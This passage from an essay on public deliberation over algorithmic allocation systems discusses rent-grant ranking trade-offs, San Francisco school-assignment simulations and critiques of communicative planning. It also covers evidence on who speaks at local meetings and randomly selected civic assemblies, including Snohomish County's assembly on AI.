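At the problem stage, the group must be free to decide against building anything. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that an algorithm's statistical properties have, at best, an unclear relationship with what happens to people. A group that starts by comparing models may therefore miss the changes that would help most. Families at 2020 workshops in San Francisco's Bayview similarly told the school district that if every school were good, the assignment rules would matter far less (SFUSD, *Study Session 1 Recap*,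 2026). That answer is more useful to a school board than to engineers hired to improve the assignment algorithm.

An organiser can keep open the option of not building a model by asking what the same money could do elsewhere before anyone demonstrates one. But deciding not to build has drawbacks too, because it leaves the existing procedure in place. At 412 Food Rescue, that would have meant continuing to send most of the food to organisations that a busy dispatcher could easily think of.

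When the group discusses the target, it would learn more from example cases than from abstract questions about weights, which are of little use. Few people could say whether homelessness should count for half of a housing score or a third, but they could look at ten imaginary applicants, see who moves up or down when the weight changes, and argue about whether the new order is better. Engineers may have to tell the group that data on its preferred target do not exist. For example, no public agency records whether a household feels safe and settled, so a group that wanted to predict this would have to choose a substitute or pay someone to collect the data.

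The choice of data raises privacy questions that measuring accuracy can't settle. An applicant may object to a housing model that uses psychiatric records, even if it predicts better with them. Engineers can build the model with and without the records and report the difference in accuracy. If the model misses two more people in every thousand without the records, the group may accept that loss to protect privacy. If it misses fifty more, some of those who objected may change their minds.

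*Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) made a similar proposal for the error trade-off six years before Gosciak and colleagues. Its example was COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Officials may care most about the tool's overall accuracy, while defendants worry about being wrongly labelled dangerous. Shen and colleagues would bring such conflicts into the open before looking for an acceptable solution. Instead of voting, participants could write a policy proposal together that shows they understand one another's views. Researchers could also measure participants' opinions before and after the discussion to see whether it changed them. Shen and colleagues did not test these ideas in their position paper, but they called for tools that would let people without technical training see the trade-offs.

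A right of appeal may not help people much if they don't know they have it. A group that includes someone with a wrong score is more likely to ask how applicants would find out about a mistake, how long a correction would take, and whether the grant or the flat would still be available by then. Engineers can make a score traceable, but someone else has to decide whether to hold a flat empty during an appeal.

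Monitoring has to cover the people who use the system as well as the model. Allegheny County has a separate tool that scores families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites an analysis that found the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward. The staff who made the decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. A committee that saw only the model's figures would have overestimated the disparity in the actual decisions, and might have approved a plan to automate them without knowing what the staff contributed.

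Organisers also need to keep track of what people have asked for. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* reports that researchers had documented a challenge among affected families, but that none of the county's official documents mention it, even as a suggestion considered and rejected. A public list of proposals, each with a reply, would make such an omission easy to spot.

Decisions will sometimes be wrongly divided between the meeting and the engineers. For example, an engineer who decides how to treat missing records may change who gets housing without realising it. One workable rule is that engineers bring a technical choice back to the group whenever it noticeably changes who gets the resource.

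### An invented example: 200 rent grants

In a hypothetical case, a city can afford 200 rent grants and has 1,000 applicants, all behind with their rent. Of these, 400 have long-standing debts and 600 fell behind recently, often because they lost a job. Engineers have produced two rankings. One prioritises the people most likely to face eviction, and the other prioritises the people whose risk of eviction a grant would reduce most. A grant can often clear a recent debt but may cover only part of an old one, so the two rankings favour different people.

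| Rule | Grants to people with long-standing debts | Grants to other applicants | Evictions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by eviction risk | 130 | 70 | 70 |
| Rank by expected benefit | 60 | 140 | 110 |
| Rule devised in discussion | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The city hires a mediator, who begins the *diagnosis* by talking to each side separately. The housing office wants to prevent as many evictions as possible. A debt charity thinks that ranking by benefit abandons the people who have struggled longest. The dispute is about what the grants are for. A technical review of the model would have missed this, because nobody disputes the accuracy of the predictions.

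When *convening* the group, the mediator can easily find people to speak for tenants with old debts, because the charity knows many of them. People who lost their jobs last month have no organisation and may not think of themselves as a group. The mediator has to look for them, since a meeting without them would probably give too much weight to old debts. Landlords, the housing office and an engineer also attend. The question in the invitation is how the city should use 200 grants, with no mention of the two rankings.

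In the *learning* stage, the participants first try to find out why some people lose their homes despite a grant, which none of them knows. The charity and the housing office choose an analyst they both trust and agree which of last year's files to examine. The analyst finds that many tenants with old debts were evicted over the part of those debts that the grant did not cover. Some landlords say they would have waited if the tenant had offered a repayment plan. The charity also has to acknowledge that its preferred ranking would prevent 40 fewer evictions, and the housing office hears from a woman who has applied three times and expects that other people will be judged better investments every year.

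The group then moves on to *inventing* options, which the engineer tests overnight. Somebody suggests a lottery, and somebody else suggests smaller grants for more people. A third idea is to reserve half the grants for people with long-standing debts and to rank the applicants in each half by expected benefit. This rule gives the debt group 100 grants and prevents 95 evictions. It is better than splitting the difference. If the city used the risk ranking in four rounds out of seven and the benefit ranking in the other three, the debt group would also average 100 grants, but the city would prevent only about 87 evictions a round:

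(4 × 70 + 3 × 110) / 7 ≈ 87

The *negotiation* is about how many fewer evictions the grants would prevent if more of them went to the debt group. Raising the group's share from 60 grants to 100 would prevent 15 fewer evictions, or about 4 for every 10 grants moved. Raising it again to 130 would prevent a further 25 fewer, or about 8 for every 10. The charity now has a good reason to stop at 100. In return, it asks the city to help tenants arrange repayment plans and to review the rule after a year. The housing office agrees, partly because the plans may prevent more evictions than the forecast shows. The council still has to approve the agreement.

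A competent engineer could have found the same rule in an afternoon by testing every possible reserve, from no grants to all 200. The meetings provided a reason to look for it, revealed the repayment plans, which were not in the data, and perhaps made people more willing to accept the result. But 15 more households lose their homes under the agreed rule than under the benefit ranking. Nobody can identify these households in advance, so nobody in the meetings can speak for them. A supporter of the benefit ranking could reasonably think that no agreement among the people present justifies the additional losses.

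### Simulation as shared evidence

The group could negotiate over the rent grants because everyone accepted the engineer's forecasts. Such forecasts usually come from simulation, in which a program applies a proposed rule to past or imaginary applicants and counts the results. A school district can change one priority, rerun its matching program on last year's applications and see which children would have gone to different schools. Gosciak and colleagues compare simulation to a designer's sketches, which make it easy to try an idea and abandon it.

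San Francisco used simulation in this way in 2014. Its school lottery gave children from areas with low test scores priority over children who lived near a school, and two school board members, Rachel Norton and Sandra Fewer, wanted to reverse the order. According to KTVU's *SFUSD board rejects effort to change assignment process*, Norton argued that better-off families in the low-scoring areas were using their priority to leave, which drained the local schools. It seemed that reversing the order might help those schools.

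Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated the change and told the district's decision-makers that it would hinder progress towards equitable access. Robertson and Salehi credit the simulations with influencing the decision to reject the proposal. The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the district projected the changes under discussion would increase racial polarisation.

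The Board rejected the change by 4 votes to 3, so the evidence did not produce agreement. It did test one of the claims in the dispute, and people who disagreed about the value of neighbourhood schools could still examine the same forecast. Norton's argument also depended on how families would respond to losing their priority, which was harder to predict. Some might enrol at the local school and help to improve it, while others might pay for a private one. A simulation that only reuses old applications can't show this, and it leaves out people who did not apply. In San Francisco, 21 per cent of African American families and 15 per cent of Latino families applied late or not at all, compared with 4 per cent of white families.

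Researchers can deal with part of this problem by modelling how families choose. *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2022) is an early version of the study behind the city's 2020 policy. It used past applications to estimate what families look for in a school, then predicted how they would rank schools if they could choose only within a zone. Zones with places reserved for disadvantaged groups would have reduced the share of minority pupils in high-poverty schools from 29 to 11 per cent and cut the average journey from 1.39 miles to 1.29. But the share of children who got one of their top three choices would have fallen from 80 to 59 per cent. Citywide choice with new priorities could also have met the diversity targets while preserving more choice, but the average journey would have grown to 1.91 miles.

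Parents can argue about figures like these without understanding the mathematics behind them. The researchers generated many zone maps, kept those with the best combinations of diversity and short journeys, and sensibly let the district use its knowledge of the city to choose among them. The Board had already insisted on compact, connected zones that families could easily understand, even if this made the other goals harder to reach, and no program could have decided whether that trade-off was worthwhile.

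A simulation becomes shared evidence only if the parties help decide what it measures. In 2014, officials used the results, but families could not run their own tests. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families would need access to the relevant information, a common language for discussing what is technically possible, and a clear view of how each change would affect the results they care about. A parent could then ask for bus journey times instead of distances in miles, which might make a plan look much worse for families without a car.

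Participants should also ask how well the model has predicted choices that were not in the data used to fit it. Pathak and Shi (2013) ran this kind of check on their model of how Boston families choose schools. Participants should be prepared for forecasts that show little difference between the options. When researchers showed San Francisco's Board some earlier simulations, Mission Local reported that many of the numbers were too close to tell which option was better. Such a result can be useful because it gives the group a reason to stop arguing about the forecast and decide on other grounds.

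The comparison researchers choose can matter as much as the accuracy of the model. The 2014 simulations suggested that giving neighbours more priority would make access less equitable. But SFUSD's *What's Happening With Student Assignment* (2020) describes a 2016 staff analysis which found the elementary schools more segregated than they would be if children attended their neighbourhood school. Both findings can be correct, because the first concerns changing priorities within a choice system and the second concerns abolishing choice. A group that had seen only one of them might have drawn the wrong conclusion about neighbourhood schools in general.

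The district did not introduce the 2020 zones, despite good forecasts and many public meetings. In August 2026, SFUSD staff told the Board that even large zones could not guarantee every child a place near home unless the district moved some programmes, because about 40 per cent of elementary places belong to language or citywide programmes that are not tied to a neighbourhood. SFUSD (2026) promises meetings with families to work out the details of the neighbourhood-based system before a final vote on 13 April 2027, but the Board's October vote has already set the direction for those meetings.

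## The objection that discussion leaves power where it is

In San Francisco the decision came before the meetings, and critics of communicative planning consider this typical of public discussion. They think people with power settle the main question beforehand or ignore the answer afterwards, and that a good meeting may help them by making the result look fair.

### How a plan came apart in Aalborg

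The best-known evidence comes from the Danish city of Aalborg, where the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg followed a plan to restrict cars in the old centre. The plan had won international praise, and the city council had approved it overwhelmingly. Gasper (2000), reviewing Flyvbjerg's book *Rationality and Power*, recounts how local business interests dismantled the plan step by step.

Owners of speciality shops dominated the steering committee of the Chamber of Industry and Commerce and wanted to keep their better-off customers, who came by car. Surveys showed that these customers' purchases mattered relatively little to the city as a whole. Aalborg's only newspaper, which had premises in the centre and its own interest in keeping the streets open to cars, reported the opposite. The Chamber and the newspaper also campaigned about a serious decline in city-centre trade, although spending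 there rose during that period. Eventually the Chamber's chair declared the plan dead, whatever the council thought, and the police declined to enforce key parts of it. The measures for pedestrians, cyclists and buses partly survived, but almost none of the restrictions on cars did. According to Flyvbjerg's evidence, the city ended up worse off than it would have been with no plan.

Flyvbjerg concludes that the powerful decide what counts as rational. According to the summary in Manage Magazine's *Power Has a Rationality that Rationality Does Not Know*, the powerful obtain the knowledge that supports their aims and ignore or suppress the rest. The more power they have, the less they need to give reasons.

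*Ideal Theory, Real Rationality* (Flyvbjerg, 2000) makes this objection to Habermas's ideal speech situation, arguing that Habermas does not explain how to get closer to it. In real conversations, speakers often prevail through eloquence, charisma or other people's dependence on them. A tenant whose lease is up for renewal may get the same three minutes to speak as the landlord but not dare to use them.

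The Aalborg case is strong evidence against relying on having the better argument, but weaker evidence against deliberation, because the conflict Gasper describes was among officials, politicians and a business lobby. The planners offered reasons but found no allies, and the alderman in charge of their department often settled matters directly with the Chamber. In the 1990s, partly in response to the Danish edition of Flyvbjerg's study, the city began to involve citizens and interest groups earlier and more widely. This approach led to a European planning prize in 1995. The original plan had also won prizes, so the award is little evidence about the traffic, but the city evidently did not take Flyvbjerg's findings as a reason to give up on participation.

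### The state, land and money

Other critics think communicative planners focus too much on the meeting and too little on what surrounds it. Tewdwr-Jones and Allmendinger (1998), in *Deconstructing Communicative Rationality*, argued that the theory gives too little weight to the politics of planning and to planners' position as professionals. A planner has an employer and a career, so if the department has promised the mayor 500 new homes this year, the planner who chairs a meeting about a building site has a reason to steer it. Gosciak and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that communicative planning assumes planners are neutral and benevolent, and that it treats Western ideas about planning as universal.

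The planning scholars Oren Yiftachel and Margo Huxley similarly objected that research on how planners talk neglects what the state does through planning, above all its control of land. Yiftachel, in *Urban Land*, later complained that planning theory remained "largely silent" on land regimes, urban citizenship and violence, especially in the global South and East. If a city invites the residents of an informal settlement to discuss a new park, a skilled facilitator can make sure that everyone speaks and that officials listen, but cannot give the residents a legal right to stay on the land. Similarly, even a good discussion of how to rank housing applicants does not fund more homes.

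Forester replied to Yiftachel and Huxley in 2000. In the title of his reply, as given in the contents list in IJURR's *The ‘Communicative Turn’ in Planning Theory*, he accused them of "far too narrow politics". In a passage from the same year, quoted in Westin's *The framing of power in communicative planning theory* (2022), Forester wrote that people should spend less time rediscovering that power exists and more time looking for its "specific types of vulnerabilities", because resistance is possible only where power is vulnerable. This is useful advice, but in giving it Forester accepts much of the criticism. A planner who looks for a developer's weak point will often find it in a planning law or a loan agreement, and changing either takes more than good facilitation.

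Some critics did not want to abandon communicative planning. In *The Communicative Turn in Urban Planning*, Allmendinger and Tewdwr-Jones sorted the criticisms into six themes. They judged that none threatened to undermine the approach, but that its supporters needed to answer them.

### Mouffe on conflict and consensus

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the goal of agreement itself. She argues that every consensus reflects who held power when people reached it and always excludes somebody. In her view, known as agonism, a healthy democracy keeps conflict in the open and lets opponents fight as legitimate adversaries. Innes (2013), in *A Turning Point for Planning Theory*, reports that Mouffe and the planning scholar Jean Hillier both expect consensus building to hide conflict. Mark Purcell, whom Westin quotes, thinks communicative planning supplies the procedures that governments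 committed to free markets need, which the public will accept as democratic but which cannot seriously challenge existing power.

The invented agreement about rent grants could have this effect. Whenever someone demands more grants, a councillor can reply that the charities and tenants have already agreed on a fair scheme. They agreed only on how to share out 200 grants, but the public may easily take this as agreement that 200 is enough.

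Innes, who helped develop communicative planning, replies that conflict is the reason for collaborating, since people without serious differences could use ordinary government procedures. Participants represent groups with something at stake, and they do not have to share values or be altruistic. Hiding their interests would make a lasting agreement harder to find. An agreement does not end the conflict, either. After the Sacramento Water Forum settled its main disputes over water allocation, a smaller group continued to meet because its members expected new disputes.

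This answers the charge that consensus requires people to pretend they agree. The charge of exclusion is harder to answer, and Innes concedes that many processes described as collaborative do co-opt or ignore poor and marginal groups. She also warns that a temporary agreement can become a permanent arrangement that favours the powerful. The group dividing the rent grants could partly protect itself by publishing, with the agreement, a list of what it still disputes, starting with the number of grants.

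### Participation-washing in machine learning

In machine learning, participation can serve the people who build a system even without meetings. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three forms of participation.

People take part through *work* when they supply the data or labour that a system needs. Photographers and low-paid online workers supplied the pictures and labels for ImageNet, a collection of millions of images that researchers used to build image recognition. Drivers who use Google Maps produce the data used to predict traffic. Most of these people never consented to the work and receive nothing for it. *Consultation* here means short projects in which designers make no continuing commitment to stakeholders. Participation as *justice* means long partnerships that benefit both sides and give communities more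 control over their lives. Sloane and colleagues also include resistance to harmful technology in this category, whether by the people affected or by technology workers.

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to win consent for decisions that the participants did not make. International development agencies, for example, have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Sloane and colleagues also describe how the workshops that cities require before approving a building project can become performances in which experts do not take people's needs into account. If deliberation were compulsory for public algorithms, some agencies would probably treat it the same way.

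Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out and paying them for their work. They also recommend that consultation suit its setting and that partnerships be genuine and long-term. They propose a searchable database of failed participation, which would supplement practice stories well, since practitioners rarely volunteer their failures. However, their distinction concerns the relationship between designers and communities more than the right to decide. A hospital could work closely with patients for ten years, pay them properly and still keep the final say over every model it uses.

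Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined the risk of co-optation in 2022. *ONION* (2025), a paper on participatory database design, summarises their concerns that companies may take over participatory methods for their own ends and that participation may replace democratic government. For instance, a firm could convene a friendly panel on facial recognition and then tell legislators that a law is unnecessary because the public has already been consulted.

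Newer work examines why such warnings have changed so little. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* counts the work of Sloane, Birhane and their colleagues, and a 2023 paper on power by Eric Corbett, Emily Denton and Sheena Erete, among research that has repeatedly found a gap between consultation and real influence. Most researchers respond by proposing a better procedure, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that the gap persists because institutions shape a system before they engage anyone, and afterwards count only the kinds of engagement they can audit. An agency can easily report that 60 people attended a workshop and left 40 comments. If most of them wanted the agency to drop the system, the report may have no place to record that. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, similarly concludes that participation can leave authority unchanged or even legitimise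 it.

This diagnosis suggests involving people before the institution commits itself. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in city projects should begin with commissioning and procurement, because people who join after officials have fixed the aims and data have little power to change either. A city that has not yet signed a contract can choose another supplier or buy nothing. If it changes course a year after signing, it might have to pay a penalty and admit a mistake.

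### Advocacy, organising and refusal

People who distrust an invitation to talk can influence a decision in other ways. In 1965 Paul Davidoff, an American planner and lawyer, proposed that planners represent particular groups as lawyers represent clients. Under this model, called advocacy planning, poor residents would have a professional to draw up their own plan, and the council would hear the case for each rival plan before choosing one. A tenants' association could similarly hire a data scientist to test the city's housing score and build an alternative. The data scientist would owe loyalty to the tenants, unlike a mediator, who has to be acceptable to everyone.

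In *Social Learning for Social Transformation*, igietseme (2022) describes advocacy planning as a response to the labour and civil rights struggles of the 1960s, and regrets that the field turned to less political, communicative approaches in the 1980s. But advocacy is also limited, because somebody has to pay the advocate and the council still makes the decision. In Aalborg, the better-researched plan lost to a technically weak one from the Chamber, partly because politicians stopped the city's planners from criticising it.

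Organising and legal action can give people the power to block a decision. Sloane and colleagues mention a tenants' association at the Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn, whose landlord wanted to replace key fobs with facial recognition. The flats were rent-stabilised, so the landlord needed the state housing agency's approval. In 2019 more than 130 tenants filed an objection with the help of legal aid lawyers, and later that year the landlord dropped the plan. The tenants did not want a fairer or more accurate version of the system, so a meeting about how to design one would not have addressed their objection.

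*Participatory AI* (2025) treats resistance of this kind as necessary where participation is absent, co-opted or too weak to deal with entrenched inequality. Refusal works best for people who can live with the existing arrangement, as the Brooklyn tenants could with their key fobs. It offers less to a homeless applicant who is poorly served by the current waiting list. Lawsuits have a similar weakness, because a court can often stop a project but seldom designs a better one. Innes observes that environmental impact assessments in the United States often lead to litigation and a stalemate that neither protects the environment nor gets the project built.

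### Forester on distorted information

Forester had been writing about power for years before most of these criticisms appeared. In *Planning in the Face of Power*, Forester (1982) examined how people use information and misinformation to influence planning. His 1989 book of the same title argues that planners who are blind to relations of power will inevitably fail.

Its analysis starts from the economist Herbert Simon's observation that nobody has perfect information, so people sensibly settle for an option that is good enough. Forester adds, following Habermas, that some gaps in what people know are systematic and avoidable. He therefore asks whether a distortion arises by chance or from the way society is organised, and whether anyone could have avoided it. In *Theory for Practice*, Forester matches each combination of answers with a response. The examples in the table imagine a city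 considering buying a housing score.

| Source of the distortion | Avoidable? | Example | What a planner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | Nobody knows how many tenants will lose their jobs next year | Settle for a forecast that is good enough |
| Social structure | No | Hospital and housing staff know different things because they do different jobs | Build contacts across the organisations |
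| Chance | Yes | One salesperson exaggerates the score's accuracy | Negotiate shrewdly and do not take the claim at face value |
| Social structure | Yes | Suppliers routinely keep error rates secret, so cities hear only about successes | Work out in advance what will be missing or misleading, and correct for it |

A planner who mistakes one kind of distortion for another will respond badly. Someone who settles for "good enough" when a salesperson is bluffing will pay too much, and someone who treats honest uncertainty as a cover-up may lose an ally. Half of the table also covers distortions that come from social structure, which undermines the claim that Forester ignores structural power.

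Forester's response to systematic, avoidable distortion is the least convincing. He compares dealing with it to shopping in a bazaar, where an experienced customer treats the first price as an opening move. But the customer's knowledge is useful mainly because there are other stalls. Aalborg's planners had the shopping surveys and could see that the newspaper was wrong, yet the city had no other newspaper. If every supplier of housing scores hides its error rates, a planner who expects this still does not know the rates. The city could refuse to buy from suppliers who keep them secret, or a legislature could require publication, but either step uses power to make suppliers disclose what they would rather hide.

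Westin identifies this as a gap in the theory. He distinguishes "power with", in which people act together towards a shared goal, from "power over", in which some people get others to do what they otherwise would not. In Westin's reading, Forester, Innes and Patsy Healey criticise illegitimate power over people and hope to replace it with power that people exercise together. Many planners in Forester's stories pressure others for good reasons, but he gives no general account of when they are entitled to do so. Such an account matters most when talks fail and somebody still has to decide.

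### When nobody can win alone

Innes gives a more direct reason for a powerful party to listen. She argues that powerful stakeholders "would not be there if they could get what they want ...". A facilitator can give everyone the same right to speak and the same information, but the parties stay in the discussion because they need one another.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a developer expects a profit of $10 million from a project, and the residents have a probability *p* of stopping it through a lawsuit or a political campaign. Without an agreement, the project is worth on average

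(1 − *p*) × $10 million

to the developer. If a deal would end the opposition, the developer gains by accepting any set of concessions that costs less than *p* × $10 million. Residents with a 30 per cent chance of winning can therefore get concessions costing up to $3 million. With a 5 per cent chance the limit is $500,000, and with no chance it is zero. Delay and legal fees would raise these limits, because the developer would pay to avoid them too.

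Discussion affects what the residents get for the money. They might ask for $3 million in cash, or discover that the developer could add a ground-floor clinic for $1 million and save hundreds of people a long bus journey, which no lawsuit would have revealed. But if the developer can build without the residents' agreement, even a good idea like the clinic depends on the developer's goodwill.

On this reasoning, when a powerful party already knows what it wants and can proceed alone, useful talk usually requires outside pressure first. The historical cases fit, since in both the weaker side showed it could cause trouble before the talk began. In nearly all the Model Cities where residents gained significant power, they had forced the change through protest. In Hawaii, Native Hawaiians had a supreme court ruling and a successful vigil behind them before business groups joined the study group.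 Neither example proves the rule, because nobody can say what a friendly invitation would have achieved.

Pressure matters less when the powerful party is undecided or mistaken about its own interests. The Chamber began to accept the thinking behind the Aalborg plan only years after blocking most of it, once the centre was congested with traffic and the surviving parts of the plan were working well. An earlier conversation with bus passengers and cyclists might have taught the shopkeepers some of this with less harm. The food charity in Pittsburgh changed its view of its volunteers without anyone threatening to sue, because its staff wanted to know how to do the job better.

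Open conflict can also leave the weaker side worse off. Aalborg's planning department lost every time a disagreement became a confrontation, and limited the damage only when it cooperated. Flyvbjerg himself concludes that reasoned argument has most influence in stable relationships where people negotiate, and very little in an open fight. He still advises people who want change to find allies and fight when they have no other way to get it. These positions are compatible if a group chooses its fights carefully and threatens only what it can carry out.

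Innes expects groups to lobby, sue or build a movement while they continue to talk, and these outside activities often strengthen the weaker parties' position in the discussion. This is easier for a trade association with staff lawyers than for a tenants' group with five volunteers, who may have to choose between the meeting and the campaign. A settlement may also require the weaker side to drop its lawsuit. If the tenants do this in return for a promise, they give up their leverage before they know whether the other side will keep it. A binding contract would be safer, particularly since Innes finds that politicians and officials often balk at carrying out what a group has agreed.

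When a developer or an agency can proceed without the agreement of the people affected, a planner can sometimes change that. A council may be able to make a permit or a software contract conditional on such an agreement, which gives those people leverage they could not have won in court. If nobody is willing to impose this condition, a community group has good reason to ask what the organiser could not do without the group's participation. If the answer is "nothing", the group might still attend to get information, but it should be wary of letting the organiser describe its attendance as consent.

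## Who takes part in open meetings and in randomly selected assemblies

Leverage is of little use to people who don't attend a meeting, or who attend but don't speak. Evidence can partly settle whether the people affected by a decision are heard at public meetings. The best evidence comes from American local government, which keeps records of who spoke.

### Who speaks at local meetings

Massachusetts requires public bodies to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston include in them the name and address of everyone who speaks. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used minutes from 97 cities and towns to study comments on projects with more than one home at planning and zoning board meetings between 2015 and 2017. They found 3,123 speakers, matched 83 per cent to the voter register, and recorded whether each comment supported the project,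 opposed it or did neither.

The speakers were nearly eight years older than other voters on average and had been registered at the same address for longer. They had also voted about twice as often. The register doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property deeds for one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39 per cent of its population but only 22 per cent of its speakers.

Across all the towns, 63 per cent of comments opposed the new housing and under 15 per cent supported it. The wider public seemed much friendlier to housing. In a 2010 referendum, 56 per cent of voters in these towns chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias of the meetings, because someone can support affordable housing in general and still have a good objection to a particular building. But the gap is large. In Cambridge, 80 per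 cent voted to keep the law, but only 40 per cent of comments supported the projects.

Einstein and colleagues explain the gap by who gains and who loses. A new block of flats brings traffic and building noise to a few neighbours, who know what to expect. Its benefits go to future tenants, who may live in another town and have never heard of it. The law widens the gap because the town must send a notice to the owners of nearby properties but cannot identify future tenants to notify them. Older people and men were more likely to speak, but they were no more likely than other speakers to oppose the housing, so a better balance of ages and sexes would not have closed the gap.

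Making attendance easier does not seem to make speakers more representative either. When the pandemic moved these meetings online, people could speak without leaving home or finding a babysitter. Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021), in *Still Muted*, matched 798 online speakers from the same area to voter records. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters, and 61 per cent of speakers opposed the proposed housing while 13 per cent supported it. The pandemic complicates this result because it hit renters and Black and Hispanic residents especially hard, which may have kept them away from the meetings.

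Martin and Venugopal (2026) had a better test in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*. They transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 Californian cities between 2015 and 2024, and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. Of the cities that let people speak remotely during the pandemic, 61 later stopped at different times, which allowed a comparison. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change the mix of speakers, except perhaps in age.

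| | Massachusetts speakers | Massachusetts voters | California speakers | California voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 59 | 51 | 53 | 48 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| White, non-Hispanic | not measured | not measured | 62% | 46% |
| Homeowners | 78% (Arlington only) | 61% (all Arlington residents) | 74% | 70% |

These figures may understate the problem for algorithmic systems. Both studies compare speakers mainly with registered voters, a group that excludes non-citizens and many people without a fixed address. A housing score or a benefits system may affect these people most.

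The evidence on opinions is harder to apply to algorithms. The Californian study covers all council business, so the bias towards older, white speakers is probably general, but the evidence of strong opposition comes only from housing meetings. Meetings about an algorithm could still draw similar opposition. If a school district proposes to remove a priority, the families who have it will know what they could lose, while those who would gain may never have heard of the rule.

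Officials are under little public pressure to correct the imbalance. de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities and found that the public prefers to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling respondents about unequal participation made them only slightly more likely to want to hear from a renter.

### Who talks once they are in the room

In *Against Deliberation*, Sanders (1997) argued that attendance alone does not make deliberation fair. Participants are expected to give calm, general reasons that others could accept. Some people have had more practice at speaking this way, and listeners already tend to believe them, so they talk more and persuade more, whatever the merit of what they say. The outcome still looks fair because everyone had a chance to speak. Sanders thought that a society needs a good deal of equality before deliberation can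 work, and that deliberation can't produce this equality by itself. She proposed a larger role for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into an argument about the common good. Scudder (2015) groups her with the philosopher Iris Young, who also thought that allowing only rational argument excludes people who speak with emotion.

Forester can answer the last of these complaints, because his mediators leave plenty of room for anger and testimony. The claim about who talks most applies equally to his meetings, and researchers have tested it.

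Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five. Each group had to agree on the fairest way to share money its members would later earn, and talked for 25 minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in a group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. They recorded each person separately and measured how long each one spoke, with 20 per cent of the group's talk as an equal share.

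| Group | Decision rule | Average share per woman | Average share per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 woman, 4 men | Majority | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| 1 woman, 4 men | Unanimous | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 3 women, 2 men | Majority | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| 3 women, 2 men | Unanimous | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 women, 1 man | Majority | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| 4 women, 1 man | Unanimous | 17.8% | 28.9% |

A lone woman spoke much less than the men under majority rule, but almost as much as they did under a unanimity rule, when the group needed her vote. A lone man also spoke more under unanimity, and took far more than his share of the speaking time. People who spoke more were more likely to be named most influential by the others. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, a related paper by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, reports that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, negative interruptions outweighed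 positive ones, and the women seemed less influential both to themselves and to others.

Karpowitz and colleagues treat their results as a reply to Sanders, since an organiser can avoid the inequality by matching the decision rule to the group. This reply is only partly convincing, because a group that resembles the population will be about half women, and the groups of three women and two men were unequal under both rules. The experiment also included only white participants, so it can't test what Sanders says about race. However, nobody chaired the discussions, and a good facilitator might have narrowed the gap.

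The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Women who were in the minority on school boards spoke less than their share 88 per cent of the time, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Speaking while female and at a disadvantage* (2016). Tali Mendelberg recommends setting rules that give everyone equal time and watching for hostile interruptions. Organisers can also use small groups, written comments and secret votes, which do not reward the most confident speaker. But a rule about time can't make people take a speaker seriously, so a meeting still needs Forester's critical listening.

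### Choosing participants by lottery

Random selection is the main alternative to letting people volunteer to speak. Organisers first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. Even in countries where such assemblies are popular, acceptance rates reach only about 15 per cent, according to Barrett and Greene, and the people who accept are not typical.

The organisers therefore hold a second draw among the volunteers so that the assembly matches the population. Suppose 600 people volunteer, of whom 450 own their homes and 150 rent, in a county where 60 per cent of adults are owners. To fill 30 places, the organisers draw 18 owners and 12 renters. Each owner has a 4 per cent chance of a place and each renter an 8 per cent chance, which corrects for the shortage of renters among the volunteers. In practice a computer program balances several characteristics at once, such as age,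 sex and neighbourhood.

The second draw corrects only for the traits that the organisers measure. If people who trust the government are more likely to answer its letters, the assembly will be more trusting of it than the population is, even if the two match closely in age and income.

Organisers usually pay participants so that they can afford to give up several days, and may also provide childcare. Experts brief the group and answer questions. Facilitators then run discussions in small groups, where it is harder for a few people to dominate.

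At the end, participants vote, and a proposal often needs well over half the votes to pass. A high threshold ensures that proposals that pass have broad support, and it protects any minority large enough to block one. It also favours whatever will happen if the proposal fails.

### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In the summer of 2025, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported that city officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council noticed the reports and passed a resolution supporting a "civic assembly" on how the county should use AI. Civic Genius, part of the National Civic League, ran the assembly in May and June 2026.

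Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations and used a program called Panel to draw a representative group from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. In Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, its director says it also hand-delivered about 250 invitations to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Participants each received free childcare and $500 for about 40 hours of work, or roughly $12.50 an hour, which is less than the state's minimum wage.

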